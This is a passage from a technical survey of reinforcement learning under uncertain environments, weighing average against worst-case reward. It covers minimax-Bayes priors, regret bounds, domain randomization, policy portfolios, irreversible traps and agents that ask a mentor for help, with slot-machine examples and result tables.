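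Suppose there are finitely many environments, actions, possible observations and rounds. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those that use the whole history, and any randomized policy is equivalent to a random choice among them. The expected return is linear in the probabilities of that choice and also linear in μ. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places:

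max over π of min over μ = min over μ of max over π

The right-hand side describes a search over tilted priors. Each prior has a highest expected return that a Bayesian agent could achieve, and the search picks the prior for which this return is lowest. The agent with the best mixed score is optimal for that prior. It starts with the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the exchange for λ = 0, where nature may choose any prior. The same proof works for other values of λ, because the problem is still a finite game in which nature picks an environment e and the agent receives λ · average(π) + (1−λ) · J(π, e). *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) had already considered the case where nature must choose from a restricted set of priors.

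The idea is older in statistics, where Hodges and Lehmann adapted Abraham Wald's minimax theory to their version with a floor on worst-case performance. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) uses Hodges and Lehmann's approach to make estimates from noisy data less sensitive to the choice of prior.

In the slot machine example, if the tilted prior gives A a probability of w, the trial pull has an expected return of 10w + 4.5(1−w) = 4.5 + 5.5w. This is more than 5 when w > 1/11. Nature can lower w only as far as 0.8λ, so the trial pull is worthwhile when 0.8λ > 1/11, or λ > 0.114, which matches the earlier result.

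The tilted prior gives more weight to environments where the agent's whole plan does badly, which may not be the ones that look bad partway through. In the earlier variant with a light, a bonus of 12 for a green light in environment B made A the worse environment for an agent that planned to pull the risky arm. With λ = 0.5, the least favorable tilted prior raises the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.9. Red is equally likely in both environments, so seeing it leaves the probability at 0.9, and the agent pulls the risky arm as planned. The agent that changed its plan in that example had in effect tilted its prior a second time, toward B.

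The tilted prior may not determine every choice. In the coupled-arms example with λ = 0, the least favorable prior gives each environment a probability of one half, so a Bayesian can optimally start with either arm. But an agent that always starts on the left guarantees only 9, because it loses the first round whenever the environment is B. To guarantee 9.5, it has to choose the first arm by tossing a coin. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the least favorable prior often makes two or more policies optimal, and that the agent must then mix them in the right proportions.

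The coupled arms also show that λ can matter much less to an agent that learns than to a fixed policy, because λ affects only the agent's first pull. With a prior of 0.8 on A, choosing the first arm by coin toss is best up to λ = 5/8 and scores 9.5. Above that, the agent should start with the left arm, and its score rises from 9.5 to 9.8 as λ goes to 1. A fixed policy's best score is 5 up to λ = 5/8 and then rises to 8.

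The tilted prior depends heavily on which environments are in the set. If the set includes environment C, where neither arm ever gives a reward, nature puts all of its share on C, and the tilt no longer affects the agent's choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly study regret because nature can make every reward zero if it is free to choose any prior.

A cutting-plane method can compute a worst-case prior over finitely many environments. The algorithm proposes a prior, finds the Bayes-optimal policy for it, and calculates that policy's regret in each environment. It then uses these regrets to rule out all priors on one side of a plane through the proposed prior. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining priors by volume, so 20 cuts leave at most about 0.03% of the original volume. The same method should work for the mixed objective if the search covers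 only tilted priors.

Finding the Bayes-optimal policy takes the most computation, because there are so many possible histories. In tests with 16 randomly generated environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues limited the runs to five steps so that they could compute everything exactly. The minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. It is still unknown whether exchanging the maximum and minimum is valid for some common infinite families of priors.

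### Why the trade-off fades in long runs

A designer can avoid much of this computation if some learner has low regret in every environment. No policy can have an average reward above Σₑ p(e) · J*(e) or a worst-case reward above minₑ J*(e). If a policy's regret is at most R in every environment, its average and worst-case rewards are each within R of these limits, so its mixed score is within R of the best achievable score for every λ and every prior. The trial-pull learner has no regret in A and a regret of 0.5 in B, so a designer who doesn't know λ or the prior can use it and score at most 0.5 below the best achievable.

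Learning is more useful in longer runs, because a good learner's regret grows more slowly than the length of the run. Wang and Si (2026) give an exact version of this result for the long-run reward per step in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. Let g(e) be the highest long-run reward per step that any policy can reach in environment e from the given starting state. A policy's regret after T steps is T · g(e) minus its expected total reward over those steps. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

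Their Theorem 1 covers any uncertainty set, rectangular or coupled, under static nature. If a learner has sublinear regret in every environment of the set, then its worst-case long-run reward per step is the best that any policy can achieve, and it equals the lowest g(e) in the set. The proof has three steps:

1. No policy can earn more than g(e) per step in environment e, so no policy's worst case can be above the lowest g(e).
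2. The learner's reward per step in e is g(e) minus its regret divided by T. The second term goes to zero, so the learner's long-run reward per step is exactly g(e).
3. This holds in every environment, so the learner's worst case is the lowest g(e), which is the upper limit from the first step.

The learner doesn't need to know which environment is worst. It never even has to plan for the worst case.

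Wang and Si state the theorem only for the worst case, but the second step of their proof implies a stronger result, which they do not state. The learner reaches the highest possible reward per step in each environment, so no policy can have a higher average under any prior, a higher worst case, or a higher weighted sum of the two. The same learner is therefore optimal for every λ and every prior, and the curve of efficient trade-offs shrinks to a single point. In the slot machine, this point is an average of 0.9 and a worst case of 0.5, because the learner gets 1 per round in A and 0.5 per round in B.

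The corollary also covers other criteria that never decrease when the return in some environment increases. These include the average with a floor (if at least one policy can meet the floor) and CVaR over environments.

Theorem 1 is useful only if a learner with sublinear regret exists. Wang and Si prove that one exists if every environment is weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. The condition excludes traps, where one early mistake can't be undone.

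In their proof, Wang and Si start from existing algorithms, which typically keep regret low with high probability over a run of known length. They turn such an algorithm into a single policy for an endless run by restarting it in periods that double in length, discarding all data at each restart. The algorithm may fail in some periods, but its regret in a failed period can't exceed the period's length. If the chance of failure is 1/√T in a period of T steps, failure adds at most √T to that period's expected regret, so the total expected regret stays sublinear.

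Discarding all the data is wasteful, and Wang and Si use the construction only to show that a suitable policy exists. Wang and colleagues give a more practical policy for discounted returns with s-rectangular sets, assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent first tries every action in every state a fixed number of times, then estimates the transition probabilities and follows the best policy for its estimates. As the discount factor approaches 1, the gap between the agent's worst-case return and the best achievable worst-case return becomes negligible compared with the largest possible return.

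These long-run results ignore early losses, and they don't hold if nature may keep changing the environment.

### Memory and domain randomization

Engineers who train robots in simulation rarely know the exact friction or joint damping of the real machine. A common remedy is domain randomization, which draws these values at random for each simulated training run. The robot then uses the resulting policy without further training in the real world. This method maximizes average reward over the simulated environments, so it corresponds to the mixed objective with λ = 1. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) ask how badly such a policy can do in whichever environment turns out to be the real one.

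In their model, the simulator contains M environments, one of which is the real one. At the start of each training run, the program picks an environment at random with equal probabilities, and the agent can't see which one was picked. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies that can use the full history. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same formulation, but with a general prior instead of equal probabilities.

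The main step in the proofs bounds the worst-case regret of the policy with the highest average reward. If some policy has regret of at most C in every environment, its average regret is also at most C. The policy with the highest average reward has the lowest average regret, so its average regret is at most C too. When the M environments are equally likely, its regret in any one of them is at most M · C, because regret is never negative and a larger value would make the average exceed C. When environment e has probability p(e), the bound for that environment is C/p(e).

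In the slot machine, the trial-pull learner shows that C can be as low as 0.5, so the policy with the highest average has a regret of at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in B. Its actual regret there is 0.5, because that policy is the trial-pull learner. The bound is loose, but it can be computed without knowing what the trained policy does.

This argument gives a good bound only if some policy has low regret in every environment, which requires memory. In the coupled-arms example, every fixed policy loses at least half a unit per round in one of the two environments. Its worst-case regret over H rounds is therefore at least H/2, so longer runs don't reduce the loss per round. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that a policy without memory can't identify its environment, and its worst-case regret can't be sublinear.

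An agent with memory can do much better than a fixed policy. The theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

- If any two environments differ noticeably in at least one state and action, the regret of the trained policy grows no faster than (log H)³. To prove this, Chen and colleagues construct a learner that visits the most informative states, rules out environments one by one, and then follows the best policy for the one that is left.
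- If some environments are almost alike, the agent may never work out which one it is in. The regret is then at most of the order of D · √(M³ · H), up to a logarithmic factor.

No method can do much better in the second case as H grows. Every history-dependent policy has regret of at least order √(D · M · H) on some set of M environments. The loss per step therefore falls in proportion to 1/√H, so a run 100 times as long has about a tenth of the loss per step.

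Simulators usually draw values such as friction from continuous ranges, which gives infinitely many environments. Chen and colleagues extend the result to this case by assuming that the trained policy earns similar returns in similar environments. The main part of their bound is divided by the probability that the simulator draws an environment close to the real one. If widening the ranges lowers that probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the guarantee becomes about 100 times weaker, other things being equal.

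In practice, training may not find the best history-dependent policy, and the real world may not match any setting of the simulator. The theory still explains why practitioners often use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. A network that receives only the current state cannot adapt, even if it trains on the same randomized simulator, unless the state reveals which environment it is in.

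### A small set of policies to choose from

Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is intractable for most problems, and training a recurrent network gives no guarantee. Engelen and colleagues propose a compromise called adaptive policy portfolios, in which a selector tries out a few precomputed fixed policies during deployment.

Their actuator example shows how quickly regret falls as a portfolio grows. The agent doesn't know the slip p. It can choose from nine calibrations c from 0 to 1, spaced 1/8 apart, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)².

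| Calibrations in the portfolio | Least favorable slip | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 or 1 | (1/2)² = 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 or 3/4 | (1/4)² = 1/16 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 | (1/8)² = 1/64 |

Halving the distance between neighboring calibrations divides the regret by four. If the selector finds the best member without losing any reward, then by the argument about low-regret learners, a portfolio with a regret of 1/64 is within 1/64 of the best mixed score for every λ.

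Minimizing regret is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy. Checking that a given portfolio keeps its regret below some limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables, even for rectangular sets in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Choosing the best portfolio of a given size is harder still for general coupled sets.

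Regret is difficult to check because it compares the returns of different policies, which depend on the same unknown probabilities. For a single policy, a program can compute the worst-case reward over a rectangular set of environments in polynomial time. Engelen and colleagues give a small example with two policies and one unknown probability x, in which the returns differ by x(1−x)/(4−x). The difference is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54, and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a program that checked only those two extremes would find no difference between the policies.

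Engelen and colleagues therefore use an approximate method:

1. Divide the range of each unknown parameter into 10 parts, which gives 100 cells for two parameters.
2. Compute the best policy for the midpoint of each cell.
3. Estimate the regret of every policy in every cell.
4. Group policies with similar patterns of regret, and keep one from each group.

The method was tested on a data center with uncertain cooling and on drones flying through uncertain wind. The table gives the largest regret found in 1,000 randomly drawn environments, averaged over three repetitions. For the drones, regret is the loss in the discounted probability of landing.

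| Problem | One policy | Two policies | Five policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone problem | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medium drone problem | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Large drone problem | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Data center | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

The second policy brought the largest single improvement in all four problems. On the large drone problem, it cut regret from about 13 percentage points to less than 2. Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes. The true worst-case regret may be higher than the table shows, because a random sample can miss the worst environment.

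The selector treats choosing a policy as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each trial, it runs one policy for 100 steps and records the return. It favors the policy with the highest plausible return given the results so far, and drops policies that are clearly worse. At any point, it recommends the policy with the highest return that the results support with confidence.

Larger portfolios take longer to search. With ten policies for the data center, the selector recommended the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, or up to a million steps of operation. The recommended policy was still nearly as good as the best one, since the selector's mistakes were mostly between policies with similar returns. But Engelen and colleagues measured only the quality of the recommendation, not the reward lost while the selector tried worse policies. In a short deployment, that loss could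 be larger than the gain from having ten policies instead of two.

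## What does learning cost in the worst case, and how can that cost be limited?

In the ten-round slot machine, the agent loses at most 0.5 in reward by trying the risky arm once. The trial risks little because a bad pull does no lasting damage, enough rounds remain for the agent to use what it learned, and the environment stays the same for the whole run. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can lose much more reward by learning or gain much less from it.

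### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose a risky pull in environment B breaks the machine, so the agent earns nothing from then on. The trial-pull learner still earns 10 in A but now 0 in B, the same rewards as an agent that pulls the risky arm ten times. Its mixed score is 8λ, so it beats ten safe pulls only when λ is above 5/8. In the original problem, the threshold was about 0.11.

Postponing the trial helps the agent no more than randomizing did for fixed policies. If it makes n safe pulls and then switches to the risky arm, its average reward is 8 − 0.3n and its worst-case reward is 0.5n. With a floor of 4, it has to make eight safe pulls and averages 5.6, while the learner in the original problem averaged 8.9. A longer run doesn't help either, because the possible gain in A and the possible loss in B both grow with the number of rounds, so the threshold stays at 5/8.

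Wang and Si give an example with three states in which no agent can learn to act well. In one environment, the first action leads from the starting state to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the second action leads to a state that gives 0 per step forever. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that knew its environment would get 1 per step in either. But the agent makes this choice only once, before it has seen anything. If it takes the first action with probability q, its expected long-run reward per step is q in one environment and 1−q in the other. Its regret is therefore at least 1/2 per step in one of them, and it minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing each action with probability 1/2.

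Wang and Si's theorem that low-regret learners are optimal for the worst case doesn't apply here, because no such learner exists. The choice of λ again affects which policy is best, however long the run. If the first environment has a prior probability of 0.8, the coin toss earns 0.5 per step both on average and in the worst case, while always taking the first action earns 0.8 on average and 0 in the worst case. Always taking the first action is therefore better when λ is above 5/8.

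Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They point out that some definitions of regret don't capture it, because they compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent reached. By that measure, an agent stuck in the worthless state has no regret, since no action there would earn more.

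### Losses that grow with the length of the run

Even without traps, an agent with the best possible long-run reward per step can miss out on a lot of reward. Suppose it takes an action that gives no reward at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an action that gives a reward of 1 at all other steps. After a million steps it has lost 1,000 units of reward, but its long-run reward per step is still 1.

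Wang and Si measure such losses by the transient value. Let g\* be the best achievable worst-case reward per step in the long run. Then

transient value(π) = minₑ lim [expected total reward over T steps in e − T · g\*]

where the limit is taken as T grows. (If the expression keeps fluctuating, the definition uses the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) In the slot machine, g\* is 0.5. The trial-pull learner ends up 0.5 behind in B and gets further and further ahead in A, so its transient value is −0.5. An agent that always pulls the risky arm falls further behind in B with every round, so its transient value is minus infinity.

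Ordinary learning algorithms typically guarantee that their regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The square root comes from noise in the observations. An agent needs on the order of 1/d² pulls to tell apart two arms whose mean payoffs differ by d. In 10,000 rounds it can't reliably detect a difference of 0.01, so it may keep using the worse arm and lose up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units, which is the square root of 10,000. When the difference is larger, the agent loses more on each pull of the worse arm but detects the difference sooner.

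Wang and Si found a way to avoid this growing loss. The transient value compares the agent with g\*, not with the best policy for the true environment. In any environment better than the worst one, a learner's lead over g\* eventually grows in proportion to T, which outweighs a loss of order √T. The growing loss therefore matters only in the worst environment, for which the designer can prepare a policy in advance.

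### Following the worst-case plan until the data contradict it

Wang and Si's policy combines the best fixed policy for the worst environment, a statistical test and an ordinary learner. It divides the run into periods of 2, 4, 8, … steps. In each period, the agent does the following:

1. It starts with the fixed policy that is optimal for the worst environment.
2. After each step, it computes how probable the transitions in this period are under a broad mixture of other models, and divides this by their probability under the worst environment.
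3. If the ratio reaches a threshold 1/ρ, or if a transition occurs that is impossible in the worst environment, the test rejects. The agent then starts the learner from scratch and uses it until the period ends.
4. In the next period, it returns to the fixed policy and uses a smaller ρ.

If the worst-environment model is true, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against that model at fair or unfavorable odds. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/ρ is at most ρ. The agent can therefore check the ratio after every step without raising the total probability of a false alarm above ρ.

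Wang and Si set ρ to 2^(−ζj) in period j, which has 2ʲ steps, where ζ is a constant above 1. With ζ = 2, the probability of a false alarm in period j is at most 1/4ʲ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a false alarm reduces the total reward by at most 2ʲ. The expected loss from false alarms is then at most 1/2 in the first period, 1/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to at most 1 however long the run lasts.

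If the true environment is a different one and running the fixed policy reveals this, the expected time to rejection grows only logarithmically in 1/ρ. Period 20 lasts about a million steps and has a false-alarm probability of at most one in a trillion, but its detection-time bound is only about 12 times that of the first period. The learner therefore controls nearly all of a late period.

The resulting guarantee is

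transient value ≥ −[2^ζ/(2^ζ − 1)] · span − 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1)

where the span is the largest difference between any two states in the total reward that the agent can expect after starting there, in the worst environment under the fixed policy. With ζ = 2, the bound is −(4/3) · span − 1. A larger ζ brings it close to −span, but slows down detection in proportion.

The policy assumes that there are no traps and that the designer knows the worst environment, which must be unique. It also requires either that the fixed policy eventually visits every state in the worst environment, or that every other environment produces visibly different transitions under that fixed policy. Wang and Si expect that a more complicated policy could relax some of these conditions, but a constant bound is not always possible. In slot-machine problems with a continuous range of possible payoffs, for example, a loss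 that grows with the logarithm of T is unavoidable.

The guarantee also covers only the worst case. In the slot machine, the worst-case plan is to pull the safe arm, which pays the same in A and B. A test based on its payoffs couldn't tell A from B, so the agent would almost never switch to learning and would earn 0.5 per round in A, where it could earn 1. Its transient value would be fine, but its average reward would be hardly better than the safe arm's. A designer with a positive λ therefore needs other environments to look different under the fixed policy, even where the worst-case guarantee doesn't require it.

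### When the environment keeps changing

Learning is useful only if the past is informative about the future. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a slot machine whose past rewards don't help predict future ones. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities before each pull, and may set them to the agent's disadvantage.

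The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 per round instead of 0.3. It does this whatever it observes, because even if arm 1 had often given higher rewards, the mechanism could lower arm 1's probability of reward as soon as the agent switched to it.

For comparison, Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent that is certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1, and has a regret of 0.5 per round if the true values are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent did better in the worst case because it pulls arm 2, whose regret can't exceed 0.3 per round. But Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to high regret, not that planning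 for the worst case beats averaging. Arm 2 is the better arm for every λ because it has a higher midpoint (0.6 against 0.5) and a higher minimum. If arm 1's range extended up to 1, its midpoint would be 0.65, and always pulling arm 1 would beat always pulling arm 2 when λ was above 2/3.

In the original slot machine, two learners that behave identically under static nature can earn different totals under changing nature. Both try the risky arm in the first round and switch to the safe arm if it fails. If it pays, the first learner plays the risky arm in every remaining round, while the second plays it until it fails and then switches to the safe arm. If changing nature chooses A for the first round and B for the rest, the first learner earns only 1 in total. The second always earns at least 4.5, because each success before the first failure puts it further ahead of the safe arm.

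| Agent | Always A | Always B | Worst sequence | A or B drawn anew each round (A: 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe pulls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Commit after one success | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 7.46 |
| Switch at the first failure | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.34 |
| Stop when another loss could bring the total below 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7.87 |

If the environment is static, switching at the first failure protects against the worst case without lowering the average reward. But if failures are only noise, as in the last column, it makes the agent give up the better arm too soon. The agent in the last row, which tracks its total reward, has a guarantee slightly lower than 4.5 and a much higher average.

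### Why caution discourages exploration

At λ = 0, the higher average reward from the trial pull has no weight, so the agent never tries the risky arm. Safe pulls look the same in A and B, so the agent never collects the evidence that could rule out B and stays just as cautious through the last round.

Delay makes exploration less attractive even for an agent that gives some weight to the average. When λ = 0.12, the trial is worthwhile with ten rounds left but not with nine, because the threshold rises from 0.114 to 0.125.

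In some settings, this reluctance is intentional. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use pessimism to discourage their agent from trying anything new. They contrast this agent with earlier optimistic agents, which assume the best plausible environment so that they will explore. A cautious agent can still learn if its safe actions happen to be informative, or if someone shows it what to do.

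### Acting cautiously while ruling out models

*Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024) studies an agent that has a short list of candidate models, called prototypes. In the paper's example, the planners of a breast cancer screening program have one model from local hospital data, another from a national research institute and a third from an international meta-analysis. Each model leads to a different screening schedule.

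The agent acts in episodes that each pass through a fixed number of stages and then restart. Every stage has its own list of prototypes for the transition probabilities. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. For each stage, it finds the state and action it has observed most often.
2. It removes every prototype whose predictions for that state and action differ too much from the observed frequencies. The permitted difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.
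3. It computes the policy with the best worst-case reward over the remaining prototypes and follows it for one episode.

The uncertainty set is rectangular, so the third step takes only one backward pass through the stages.

The true prototype stays on the list throughout with a probability the designer can choose, such as 95%. While it is on the list, the worst-case reward the agent computes before each episode is a lower bound on its expected reward in that episode. Total regret over T episodes grows no faster than √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. After finitely many episodes, only the true prototype remains and the agent's policy is optimal. This takes longer if the prototypes are more alike.

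The agent never explores on purpose, but it can still identify the true model under an assumption that Sun and colleagues make. They assume that if two prototypes are close for one state and action, they are also close, up to a constant factor, for every other state and action in the same stage. Any action therefore helps the agent tell the prototypes apart. The slot machine violates this assumption because A and B are identical for the safe arm but different for the risky one. An agent that started with both on its list would pull the safe arm forever. The guarantees also require the true model to be on the list. The restarts limit the damage from a mistake to one episode.

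Sun and colleagues tested the cautious agent on a small grid in which moves sometimes go the wrong way. They compared it with UCBVI, a standard optimistic learner that doesn't use the prototypes, and with an agent that acts as if the prototype closest to the data were correct. When the prototypes satisfied the assumption, the cautious agent performed best in the early episodes. With four randomly generated prototypes, which need not satisfy the assumption, it had better policies than both other agents for the first 2,000 episodes. With ten random prototypes, it was ahead of UCBVI for the first 400 episodes, but UCBVI was slightly better after about 2,000. The benefit was therefore greatest early in learning and with fewer prototypes.

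### Deferring to a mentor

A mentor who knows the environment can make even the trap harmless. Suppose the agent lets the mentor make the first pull in the version where the slot machine breaks in B. The mentor pulls the risky arm in A and the safe arm in B, so the agent learns which environment it is in. The agent then copies the mentor for the remaining nine rounds and earns 10 in A and 5 in B, as much as if it had known the environment from the start. This assumes that using the mentor doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

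Cohen and Hutter analyze a much more general agent. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world models, which may depend on the whole history and contain traps, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it considers the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over those models, and then decides whether to follow that policy or ask for help:

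1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs.
2. It computes the return it would get if that mentor acted in that world.
3. If this exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers if its own worst-case return is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected return of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. This holds for any event that the agent's models are complex enough to detect.

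The proof uses a twin of the true environment that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so the agent's belief in the twin relative to the true environment doesn't change. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent prefers another action or defers. Unlike environment C, which never gives any reward, the twin doesn't make all policies equally good, because its rewards stop only after an unprecedented event.

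The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most (1−β) divided by the prior probability of the twin. If that prior is 0.001, a bound of 1% requires β = 0.99999. So the agent must be extremely pessimistic if the twin is at all improbable. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which would raise the agent's belief in the true environment and in its twin.

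The results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Avoiding a catastrophe also depends on the mentor not causing it. The agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on early losses. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in such general environments.

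Later work gives bounds under stronger assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, maximize the probability that the agent gets through the whole run without a catastrophe. A low average risk per step isn't enough, since a 0.1% risk per step compounds to about 63% over 1,000 steps. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent with a mentor must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty.

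The agent can do better if it can transfer advice between similar situations and the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. Then, as the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method from avoiding catastrophes to earning reward in environments with traps. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has already taken that action in a similar enough state, the agent takes it too. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

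The number of questions grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of values that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with n = 1 asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With n = 10 it asks more than 500,000, so the guarantee is of little practical use when states are complicated.

These bounds compare the agent with its mentor, so an overcautious mentor may produce an overcautious agent. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 algorithm by Vanessa Kosoy approaches the best possible reward even with such a mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, but it requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

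## What have experiments found when adaptive agents and fixed policies are compared?

Experiments rarely compute a score that combines average and worst-case reward. Most measure regret, CVaR or the return under a few chosen attacks, and several compare only agents that learn. But when a study reports results for both favorable and unfavorable conditions, readers can calculate which weights would favor which agent.

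### A slot machine with a trap

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a second slot machine, this time one where learning is possible. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that pays more often has a small chance of triggering a trap, which gives a reward of −1000. The other arm is harmless in both worlds.

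The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the two ways of arranging the arms, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do, with a prior of either 99% or 1%. One kind of Bayesian agent is greedy and pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

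The experiment measures regret. Only one run in 20 has a regret above the 95th percentile.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
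| 99% | Thompson, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each trapped pull. A trapped pull then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the harmless arm's 0.3. One trapped pull therefore gives a regret of 9.6, and 100 trapped pulls give 960.

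The greedy agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky. In about a third of runs, no catastrophe occurs within 100 pulls, so it never switches. This can also happen with a prior above 1%, because a single pull of the trapped arm looks worthwhile whenever the agent puts the chance of a risky world below 4% (0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3).

The infra-Bayesian agent also learns which arm gives reward more often, but uses this to avoid it. In a safe world, this loses 0.4 on almost every pull. Pulling the harmless arm gives no evidence about the trap, so the agent never becomes less cautious.

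Suppose a designer gives weight w to the mostly risky scenario and 1−w to the mostly safe one. The weighted median regrets are

- infra-Bayesian: 9.6w + 39.6(1−w)
- greedy with a prior of 1%: 609.6w + 0.4(1−w)

The infra-Bayesian agent has the lower total when w is above 39.2/639.2, or about 0.06. This threshold is only a rough guide because it weights medians, and a designer would normally want to weight means. But even if the infra-Bayesian agent's regret in the risky scenario were 50 instead of 9.6, the threshold would rise only to about 0.07.

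We can also express the threshold in terms of λ by treating the two scenarios as the two worlds. The risky world is the worst case for both agents. If its prior probability is 1%, its total weight in the mixed objective is 0.01λ + (1−λ), which is above 0.06 when λ is below about 0.95. The cautious agent therefore wins for most values of λ, even if the designer considers the trap very unlikely. But against a greedy agent with the correct prior in each scenario, the cautious agent only ties in the risky scenario and loses in the safe one.

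Both agents learn, and the experiment has no fixed policy, but we can calculate how one would do. If the two arrangements are equally likely, a fixed policy pulls the better-paying arm half the time on average, because it can't learn which arm that is. Its expected regret is 480 in a risky world and 20 in a safe one. The cautious learner has much lower regret in the risky world but higher regret in the safe one.

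### Risk-averse planning with and without learning

An earlier study, *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021), does include a planner that never updates its model. The study measured the mean and the CVaR of the total return. Each run used a new environment drawn from the prior, so a run could turn out badly because of a bad environment, bad luck or both.

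The proposed planner updates its beliefs after every step and searches through possible futures. It treats the search as a game against an adversary that can make bad outcomes more likely, but only as much as CVaR allows. A second planner also optimizes CVaR but doesn't learn, and it uses a single model with averaged transition probabilities. A third planner learns but maximizes only average reward.

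There were two test problems:

- In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and makes six bets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It doesn't know the probability of winning, which averages 10/11 under the prior.
- In a driving task, a car crosses a network with four types of road and learns how long each type takes. Its return is 80 for arriving, minus the travel time.

The table gives results over 2,000 runs for planners that aimed at the worst fifth, and for the planner that maximized the mean.

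| Planner | Betting: mean | Betting: worst fifth | Driving: mean | Driving: worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, risk-averse | 46.8 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Doesn't learn, risk-averse | 39.9 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 20.4 |
| Learns, maximizes the mean | 59.4 | 17.1 | 50.2 | 21.5 |

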